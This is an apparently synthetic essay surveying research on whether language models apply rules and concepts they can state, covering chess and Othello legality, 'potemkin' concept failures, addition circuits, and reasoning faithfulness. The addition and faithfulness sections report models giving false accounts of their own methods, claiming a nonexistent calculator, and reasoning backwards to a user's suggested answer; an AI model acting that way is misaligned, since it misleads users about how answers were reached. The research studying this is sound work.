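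In one random position, White was in check and had a pawn on b7, one step from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured with a knight. Both moves illegally left White in check. GPT-4o tried to move from b7 sideways to g7, which a rook could do but a pawn cannot, so it may have misidentified the piece on that square. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made a legal move out of check, but it was a losing one.

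Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, produced the first kind of error on purpose. They trained small models on records of chess games but left every reply to a check out of the loss. The models still received these replies as input but were never trained to predict them. When in check, a model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check. A normally trained model put 2% on such moves. The first model had learned how the pieces move and where they stood, but it had not learned to protect its king.

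After Marosi and Antal restored the missing part of the loss, the model quickly learned to answer checks. Within a million tokens, a third of the probability had shifted away from moves that ignored the check. A new model needed more than 100 times as many tokens to learn this.

So a model can make an illegal move in check because it doesn't know one rule. But a general-purpose model has surely read many times that a player must answer a check. If it is ignorant of the rule, it is ignorant in the same way as Ryle's pupil, who can recite the rule but has not learned to apply it.

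### Separating the rules from the board

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) more directly tested the skills needed to make a legal move. Its basic tasks include listing every legal move, naming the piece that gives check and writing out the board after up to 15 moves. An answer with one move missing counted as wrong, but GPT-5 with reasoning still got 97% of these tasks right. The positions came from real games and puzzles, which may be why it did so much better than on scattered pieces.

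Over the whole benchmark, which also covers tactics and strategy, GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square, invented a piece, or reasoned incorrectly about which moves were legal. In other cases its analysis was sound but its final move did not match the analysis, much as Gemma 2 calculated the right button and then pressed another.

Wen and colleagues also gave two weaker models a list of the pieces and their squares. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on the benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. Misreading the board therefore explains some of their errors. The rest were not necessarily errors about the rules, since many of the questions required tactics or judgement.

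A model can also lose track of the position over a series of moves. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which classifies errors in chess commentary, separates this error from misreading a position.

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) instead tested models with and without access to a list of legal moves. Models played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random, and a score of 50% meant as many wins as losses. With the board in FEN, xAI's Grok 3 Mini scored 63.3% when it could request the list and 36.7% when it could not. OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from 95.0% to 86.7%, which could be chance with so few games. Both models could see the board either way, so the list mainly spared them from applying the rules to it. But the list also protected them if they misread the board, so the experiment does not completely separate misreading the board from misapplying the rules.

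Even with the list, models without reasoning text lost an average of 71.9% of their games because they ran out of turns or attempts without making a valid move. Many of these failures probably had more to do with following the required procedure than with chess.

More capable models can make legal moves without being given a list of them. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play each other, with up to four attempts at each move. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro, tended to build up its advantage through the middle of the game and into the endgame, long after any memorised opening would have ended. To do this, it must have regularly found legal moves in new positions.

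Ryle's boy also protests when his opponent breaks the rules, so a model's judgements of legality matter as well as its moves. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate legal positions without pawns, and then the same positions rotated 180 degrees, which puts White's pieces where Black's usually are. The rotated positions were also legal, but the models often declared them illegal. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of the positions that really were illegal. Unfamiliar positions can therefore distort what a model says about a position as well as the moves it makes, and a disconnect between statements and behaviour would not explain this.

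### Models that play but cannot state the rules

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions, each labelled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish. The model reads a position in FEN notation and outputs only a move, so it cannot state any rule. The researchers removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on such positions and on other unusual ones.

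All of the model's moves were legal in positions like those it had trained on. The share of legal moves was 99.6% in unfamiliar puzzles, and between 96% and 98% on boards with extra pieces or a shuffled starting row. It was 90.2% even on boards where White had up to 15 knights and four rooks. A piece was pinned in 342 of the cases the researchers examined, and the model illegally moved the pinned piece in four of them. Those four were its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles.

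These results are much better than those of the large models without reasoning text, but the tests were also easier. Several of them never included a check, the situation that the large models most often got wrong. A starting position never contains a check, and on the boards full of knights, Black has only a king, so White cannot be in check. Still, the model was never given the rules and learned to move legally on very strange boards from examples of good moves alone.

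A model's success at chess can also be narrow. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes a model with 25 million parameters that can only do chess puzzles but beat several chess-trained language models at beginner-level ones.

### Acting in accordance with a rule and following it

A child who copies every move from a book of master games makes legal moves, but she is not following the rules of chess. She will not know what to play once her opponent makes a move that is not in the book. To follow a rule, she must choose her moves at least partly because of it, whether or not she can state it. Legal moves in unfamiliar positions are evidence that a model follows rules, because it has no moves to copy there. Researchers have looked for more direct evidence inside models that play a simpler game.

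In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on empty squares of a board. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was given only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. Researchers could still use probes to read the state of the board from its activations, and when they altered the activations that encode the board, its next move changed. Its moves therefore depend on the board it represents, though this does not yet show that they depend on a rule.

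Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of Othello in OthelloGPT's activations. Simple probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing a disc that traps nothing, and moving out of turn. OthelloGPT gave illegal moves little probability, though this rose to about 7% near the end of the game. Cao and colleagues did not alter the activations that their probes detected, so it remains open whether the model uses them to choose legal moves.

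A version of OthelloGPT trained on championship games behaved more like the child with the book. Vafa and colleagues found that it predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games treated identical boards as the same. Random play leads to a much wider variety of positions, so memorised sequences are less useful for predicting it. General-purpose language models have probably learned chess mostly from real games, which are more like the championship games than the random ones.

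Marosi and Antal show how little of a rule a model may learn from examples. They took a model trained on games without any checks and gave it about 3,000 example replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% against new knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%. A player who had learned that the king must not stay under attack would have improved at both. The model had learned a habit that matches the rule for one kind of check. Davies's standard for tacit knowledge would require a single mechanism to produce the replies to both kinds.

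### What an illegal move shows

A model can make an illegal move because it does not know the rule, has lost track of the board, or fails to apply a rule it knows. The two sets of results for GPT-5 narrow the possibilities. More reasoning cut its illegal moves in random positions from 65.0% to 12.4% without changing its parameters or giving it new information. In most of the positions where it moved illegally with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 must therefore have known enough about the rules and been able to work out the board, but either did not work it out or did not apply the rules to it. The reasoning text may have helped with either step, and reading it would be one way to find out which.

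When the rules are in the prompt, it is clearer that a model had a rule available and did not apply it. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports on models that received the complete rules of various games in a formal language. In a game called battlebrushes, players may move only up, down, left or right, but the models tended to propose diagonal moves. The rule for legal moves used the word "adjacent", which the prompt defined separately. The models may have relied on the word's ordinary meaning, which includes diagonal neighbours.

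Further training can also change how often a model makes legal moves. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that a model trained only to imitate examples made legal moves 38% of the time in a July 2026 test, while a version also trained with rewards did so 61% of the time. The paper does not claim that the second version played stronger chess, and the higher rate does not show whether that version applied the rules more often, read the board more accurately or learned safer habits.

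Researchers could test whether illegal moves reflect Broersen's disconnect or only a failure to track the board. They could take a position in which a model often moves illegally and ask it, in separate runs, for the relevant rule, the location of each piece and whether its king is in check. They could also change a rule, for example by stating in the prompt that queens may jump over knights in this game. A model guided by stated rules would then start making such jumps when they were useful, while one that only repeated patterns from its training would not.

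## Concepts: defining them and applying them

A model can use a concept such as rhyme in several ways, by defining it, recognising examples of it or producing new ones. When asked about the ABAB rhyme scheme, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out", and it chose "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

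Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such a failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. They argue that exams written for people cannot show whether a model understands a concept, because people and models may misunderstand it in different ways.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

Teachers can't check how a student would judge every possible poem, so they ask a few questions. This works because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables (the right pattern is 5-7-5) will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake when writing poems, so one question about the definition is enough to reveal it.

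Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that only a person who understands the concept can answer correctly a keystone. Here is a simplified version for the haiku, with invented interpretations:

| Who is answering | Definition given | Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who understands | 5-7-5 | Yes | No |
| Person with the wrong syllable count | 5-8-5 | No | Yes |
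| Person who thinks any three lines will do | Any three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | 5-7-5 | Yes | Yes |

If people interpreted the word only in these ways, the definition alone would be a keystone. The question about the 5-7-5 poem would not be one, because a person who accepts any three lines also answers it correctly. The model answers the keystone question correctly but still misclassifies the 5-8-5 poem.

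In the formal version, an interpretation is a function f that gives 1 to every text that is a valid definition or example of the concept and 0 to every other text. If f* is the correct interpretation and F is the set of interpretations that people have, then S is a keystone if it is a minimal set for which

f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f*.

This guarantee covers only interpretations in F. If a model can have an interpretation that no person has, that interpretation may agree with f* on all of S but differ elsewhere.

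The logic is sound, but a definition may be a poor keystone even for people. A student can memorise the definition of a Nash equilibrium and be unable to find one in a game, much like Ryle's chess pupil. If F includes people like him, a correct definition is weak evidence that anyone understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before crediting her with understanding it.

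Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and measured how often a model that passed could correctly answer all ten further questions about using the concept. The share rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 when four classifications were added. They call the gain modest, but ten correct answers is a strict standard. A model that got each question right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 40% of the time.

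### The benchmark and its scale

The benchmark covers 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define each one and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Where a model had defined a concept correctly, they looked at how well it did three other things:

- **Classifying.** The model said whether an example was a true instance of the concept.
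- **Generating.** It wrote an example under extra conditions, such as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) about friendship that contains the word "gravity".
- **Editing.** It changed or completed an example so that it would, or would not, be an instance.

The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. These numbers are not on the same scale. Half of all guesses at a yes-or-no question are right, so the researchers divided the error rate for classification by the 50% that guessing would give:

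0.275 / 0.50 = 0.55.

The models thus got 27.5% of the classifications wrong, not 55%. The scaling has a rationale, since a model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would be right 72.5% of the time. But the other two figures are plain error rates, so classifying, which looks like the hardest task, had the fewest errors. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 as the overall figure for classifying, although its rates for the seven models still average 0.55.)

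Averaging the models' plain error rates within each subject gives a more uneven picture:

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

### What counted as a failure

The biases have the highest error rate for classifying and the lowest for generating. The examples to classify were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and their majority view counted as the right answer. In one post, a man worries that his girlfriend guards her phone, and reasonable people could disagree about whether he is being naively cynical about her motives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority in 31% of its classifications, but the psychologists found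 no mistakes in the examples of biases that it wrote or edited. It could evidently produce clear cases, so many of its classification errors may have been disagreements about unclear ones.

Vague labels cannot explain the failures in game theory, because a program checked the examples that models produced. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time. But these prompts were demanding. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse), and sometimes all the numbers had to be different. A response that met the definition but broke another condition still counted as a failure. DeepSeek-R1, which writes reasoning text, misclassified only 9% of the game theory examples but failed 63% of the time when constructing one. Each model had only one attempt per concept, so its failure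 rate for generating game theory examples is based on at most nine responses.

The paper has no human comparison group. Instead, Mancoridis and colleagues rely on examples chosen to show mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. Some are persuasive. For example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but failed to give a possible length for the third side when the other two were 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have been correct. It is much less clear how many people who can define a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium could construct one when asked.

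Some failures may also occur because the model lacks a skill needed to apply the definition. To complete a haiku, a model has to count syllables, but it reads text as tokens, which do not mark syllables. A model that miscounts could still know what a haiku is, just as a model that misreads a chessboard could still know how a queen moves. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) favours a deeper explanation, close to Broersen's, in which models develop separate pathways for knowing about a procedure and for executing it. The benchmark records only whether the final answer was right, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

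### Whether models disagree with themselves

A model that consistently mistook 5-8-5 poems for haiku would still have a concept of haiku, though a wrong one. To find out whether models are inconsistent instead, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine of them for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. Because this test needs no human labels, it works better than the main benchmark for concepts as vague as naive cynicism.

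They also built an automatic procedure for exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also had to insert a subtle error into each answer and grade the altered version. Every grade that differed from the expected one counted as a potemkin. In one case, a Claude model correctly said that two people were third cousins because one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked that answer wrong.

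Both measures use the doubled scale. In plain percentages, the results for some of the models were:

| Model | Disagreed with its own examples | Gave an unexpected grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 2% | 33% |
| Average of all nine | 11% | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting ideas of the same concept. This fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet well but Qwen2-VL poorly, since Qwen2-VL misclassified a third of the benchmark's examples but rarely disagreed with itself about examples it had generated. Either it had a consistent but mistaken idea of many concepts, or its own examples were easier to classify. The two measures also rank the models very differently, so they can't both be measuring one general tendency to incoherence.

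The researchers describe the automatic figure as a lower bound on misunderstanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and if it accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses the mistake. This argument is good for the original answers but weaker for the altered ones. If a model tries to insert an error and fails, the answer is still correct. If the model then grades that answer as correct, the procedure counts a potemkin even though the grade is right. Failing to write a convincing error may show some misunderstanding, or only that the model didn't follow an awkward instruction.

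### Judging definitions of software terms

The seven models in the main benchmark date from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark on models from late 2026, but several 2026 studies examine parts of the same question.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can recognise a correct definition. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering and made a false version of each, either by deleting a phrase or by replacing words with related ones. They expected models to accept almost all the genuine definitions, which had probably been in the training data, and to miss many of the false ones. For most models the opposite happened:

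| Model | Genuine definitions accepted | False definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 37.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano, without reasoning | 32.9% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 22.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% |

A program that rejected everything would score 0% in the left column and 100% in the right, so the high numbers on the right are due in large part to a tendency to reject. Across the two columns, Opus 4.6 averages 69% and GPT-5.2 without reasoning averages 56%, while guessing would average 50%.

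Opus 4.6 made a different kind of mistake. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 of its explanations for accepting a false definition and judged that in 62% of them, Opus had recognised or engaged with the flaw but accepted the definition anyway. For example, the standard defines demand paging as a technique in which a computer moves pages of data from auxiliary to main storage only when it needs them. The false version left out "to main storage", and Opus accepted it even though its own explanation described the pages as going into main memory. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and the verdict are somewhat independent in such cases.

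A less dramatic possibility is that Opus filled in the missing words without noticing, as a human reader probably would, since the shortened definition contains nothing false. Where Opus did mention the omission, it may have thought it too minor to matter, in which case its verdict would follow from its reasoning and a lenient standard. The prompt asked only whether the definition was "correct" and didn't specify how complete it had to be. GPT-5.2 with reasoning erred towards strictness. In 62% of the sampled cases where it rejected a genuine definition, Ejaz and colleagues found its criticism coherent and accurate but too demanding.

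The evidence for independence is also indirect. Vendors usually hide or summarise a model's reasoning text, so the researchers judged the explanation that came with each verdict. They cannot tell whether Opus had identified the omission before it decided. The study tests only whether models can judge definitions, and a programmer might reject the official wording of "demand paging" but still write a good paging system.

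### Missing knowledge and failed application

A model can answer a question about a concept wrongly because it doesn't know something or because it doesn't apply what it knows, and the two are easy to confuse. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) asked models to explain new Chinese expressions and then restore the original form of each. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed to restore 24.2% of the expressions it had explained correctly, and Gemma 3 failed to restore 54.1%. These models may have lacked a fact about the expression's history rather than had trouble applying the concept, just as many English speakers know what a laser is but not what the letters originally stood for.

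One way to separate the causes of error is to put the required knowledge in the prompt. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, has sets of questions that require the same knowledge but progressively more application of it. When the prompt contained that knowledge, seven of the eight models got at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions right. At the hardest level, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised that accuracy by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points. The prompt contained the relevant facts in both cases, so at least some of the remaining mistakes were failures to apply them.

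The strongest models seem to have much less trouble with this when they need only the definition. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra rarely failed to apply the new meaning when a prompt redefined a familiar word. An answer that changes with the stated definition meets Broersen's standard of counterfactual dependence, though the definition here came from the prompt rather than the model.

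*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's own statements. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to work out the laws of an invented world, rewrite them in a form ready for use, and predict quantities. The researchers were most worried that a model would state the right physics but compute the wrong numbers, which did not happen in any of 45 predictions. In two of its five trials, Claude stated the laws correctly but dropped or distorted one when rewriting them. Its predictions in those trials still passed, so either they did not need that law or Claude was not relying on the version it had just written.

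## Addition: the method described and the method used

A model that states a chess rule and then breaks it makes a visible mistake. But a model can also give the right answer and describe a correct method that it didn't use. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

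Schools teach this method, and it does give 95. But when the researchers traced the calculation inside the model, they found a different one.

### Two paths to 95

Haiku works out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit separately. One path uses the rough size of the two numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other takes the final digits, 6 and 9, and looks up the last digit of their sum, 5, in what amounts to a memorised addition table.

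The estimate can be fairly rough, because any ten whole numbers in a row include exactly one that ends in 5. If the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. The tens digit comes from the estimate, so the model does not need to carry.

Haiku also uses its addition table outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to predict the year of publication. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the same entry for 6 and 9 helps it predict 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The prediction therefore has the counterfactual dependence on the entry that Broersen asks for. The model can state that 6 + 9 = 15, and something very close to that fact also guides the year it writes in the citation.

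### How the researchers traced the paths

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the original network hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of it. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, units that often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. Only about 235 are active at a typical token. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They then dropped the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

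The substitute might reach the same answer in a different way, so its paths are only hypotheses about Haiku. To test them, the researchers reversed the activity of chosen features in Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. When they reversed those for "ends in 9", it answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92.

These answers don't rule out carrying. The sum 9 + 9 = 18 also leaves a 1 to carry, so the school method would give 98 too. Better evidence against carrying is that suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, because in the school method the tens depend on the ones. A sharper test would make Haiku treat 59 as ending in 0 without disturbing the estimate. The sum would then end in 6. Haiku would answer 86 if it carried, since 6 + 0 leaves nothing to carry, but an estimate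 near 92 would favour 96.

The method shows what information moves from one token to another but not why. It leaves part of the computation unexplained and overlooks features that matter because something has switched them off. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The unexplained part of the calculation could still include a carry, although the two paths are enough to produce 95 without one.

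### Carrying in other models

Other researchers have looked for the carry directly. *MIB* (2025) describes a test in which researchers swapped a Llama model's activations between sums with a carry and sums without one. At first the swaps seemed to show that the model stored the carry in its middle layers. The test failed completely with randomly chosen pairs of sums, so the activations may have held something that was correlated with the carry in the first set of sums.

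*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports something closer to the school method, with largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. Changing the units circuit did not make the model carry a 1 into the tens, which suggests that a separate mechanism handles carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) infers carries from mistakes. If a digit is one too low, the model presumably missed a carry. This assumes that the model otherwise adds the digits correctly, which the researchers checked.

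Models write the leftmost digit first, so they have to anticipate carries that a person working from right to left would already have worked out. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), they do this by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the units add up to 12, and the carried 1 raises the tens from 9 to 10, so 1 must also be carried into the hundreds. A model that looked only one digit ahead would miss this second carry, because the tens digits alone add up to 9, and would write 302 instead of 402.

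The method matters to anyone relying on the answer to this sum, because a model that explained its addition as Haiku did would lead a user to expect 402. The two methods give the same answer on easy sums but not on harder ones, where a user would most want an accurate description of the method.

### A false report or an answer to another question

Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may want to know how the answer was actually reached or what justifies it. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see the working. A pupil who noticed that 36 + 59 is one less than 36 + 60 may still write out the columns, because that is what the teacher will mark. If the question is read as a request for justification, Haiku correctly explained how to add 36 and 59.

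The way models learn makes this reading attractive. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. People who explain a sum almost always describe carrying rather than combining a rough estimate with a last digit.

But the question was about what Haiku had done, and Haiku answered in the first person and the past tense. Taken literally, its claim about carrying is false, though its claim about adding 6 and 9 is nearly right. The charitable reading would be stronger if Haiku could describe its real method when asked more clearly. Researchers could ask it how people add, how it adds, and whether it carried or estimated, and compare the answers, but the published exchange contains only one question. On either reading, the reply is good evidence that Haiku knows the school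 method but almost no evidence about the method it used.

Some evidence suggests that models can explain themselves better than they do here. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations written by outside models did, even stronger ones. But an explanation can help predict behaviour without describing the mechanism. For example, "I carried the 1" fits the correct answer to 36 + 59, which is 95, even if the model added the numbers another way.

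The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models were no better at working out their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) than another model's.

Training may help models describe their own workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations. Haiku's false description may therefore reflect what its training rewarded rather than a permanent inability to give a true one.

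### Writing the carry down

Haiku explained its method after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, it can read the carry when it adds the tens instead of estimating the size of the sum. It still has to work out 6 + 9 internally, but if it then uses the written carry, it is following the method it describes.

To check, someone could change the written carry to 0 and let the model continue. If it answered 85, that would show it relied on the text. If it answered 95, it would have either got the tens digit some other way or noticed the mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments of this kind on Claude models, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes.

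Researchers call reasoning text faithful when its steps match the ones that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced both faithful and unfaithful examples in Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation.

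In a third example, the user claimed to have worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to give a cosine of 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different final answer, Haiku changed its written steps to reach it. This did not happen with the square root, which Haiku could calculate.

### How often reasoning text is faithful

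Larger studies often use hints because tracing each answer takes a lot of work. Researchers add a hint to a question, find cases where the hint changes the model's answer, and check whether the reasoning text mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. In Young's 2026 study of 12 open-weight models, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The two studies may differ because they measured faithfulness differently, so the higher figures are not clear evidence of progress.

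In Young's study, a model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which rewarding models only for correct answers made their reasoning 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful, without reducing accuracy. This is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on whether the model used the steps it wrote. In another study, altering a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70% to 85% of the way through its reasoning.

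*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, though not entirely faithful.

A model can score low on hint tests and still rely on the steps it writes. It may have used everything it wrote, even though it left out the hint. The tests also tend to use questions that a model could answer without writing much. In a long calculation, the model may be unable to reach the answer without reading its own intermediate results.

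### Whether the gap is built into the architecture

In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zheng Zhang argues that language models can explain procedures they cannot reliably carry out, and that their architecture causes this. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, using the same two numbers as an example and this time saying that 9.9 is larger.

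Zhang tested three models on multiplication without tools. In one condition, the models had to answer without breaking the problem down. In the other, the prompt gave the whole procedure and the models wrote out each step. The second condition used 20 or 21 problems per model at each length.

| Model | 5-digit numbers, no steps | 5-digit numbers, written steps | 10-digit numbers, no steps | 10-digit numbers, written steps |
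|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zhang emphasises that Claude and Gemini could write a perfect plan for adding 10-digit numbers but never got the final answer right. With 5-digit numbers, however, when the prompt included the procedure, Claude went from about one right answer in ten to all of them, and Gemini from none to 19 out of 20. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang's claim that token prediction provides no mechanism for instructions to guide execution.

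The failures with longer numbers may come from small errors that accumulate. Claude and Gemini got 95% to 100% of the individual steps right but made mistakes in the final addition. The product of two 10-digit numbers has about 20 digits, so a model that got each column of the addition right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). A person with no chance to check their work would often make mistakes too.

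Zhang's theoretical arguments are weaker than the experiment. One is that a feed-forward layer, a standard component of these models, computes a function made up of linear pieces, and no such function equals x × y for all numbers. This is true, but long multiplication only requires multiplying single digits and adding the results. A model can memorise the 100 possible products of two digits, and addition is linear.

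Another argument, that multiplication lies outside TC⁰ (a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve), is mistaken. Complexity theorists have long known that such circuits can multiply whole numbers of any length if they are wide enough. A fixed number of layers therefore doesn't make multiplication impossible, though training may not find such a circuit. Zhang also cites a proof that writing intermediate steps lets a model solve problems beyond TC⁰.

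The evidence that explaining a method and carrying it out use separate pathways comes from Llama 2, a 2023 model. Its activations for sentences such as "To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts" formed a different cluster from those for "56 × 76 = 4256". But the two kinds of text differ in length, vocabulary and purpose, so separate clusters would appear in any model that can tell them apart. To show that the pathways are unconnected, someone would have to change the activations behind the explanation and find that the calculation stayed the same.

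Zhang limits the analysis to models without tools or written reasoning, but expects reasoning models to face similar constraints and doubts that they can reason in a principled way. A mathematical result from 2026 makes that doubt hard to maintain. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

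The proof does not show that Claude could multiply two 10-digit numbers without writing anything down. A checker can reject a faulty step and let the model try again, which Zhang's test did not allow.

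## Facts: what a model says and what its internal states encode

Claude 3.5 Haiku got 36 + 59 right but described a method it hadn't used. When someone asks a model for a fact, there is usually no method to describe, so we need to check the answer itself. A model may give a wrong answer even though it encodes the right one, in which case its statements understate what it knows. It may also fluently state something it has no basis for.

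### Right answers that a model doesn't give

Volvo makes a bus called the B58, and BMW makes an engine with the same name. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 which company produces the Volvo B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. But a probe trained on the model's activations scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong answer.

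Since a single answer is weak evidence, Gekhman and colleagues collect many plausible answers, score each one, and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the right answer has the higher score) / (all pairs).

The scores can come from the probability that the model would write the answer, from the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct, or from a probe. For the Volvo B58, they were:

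| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
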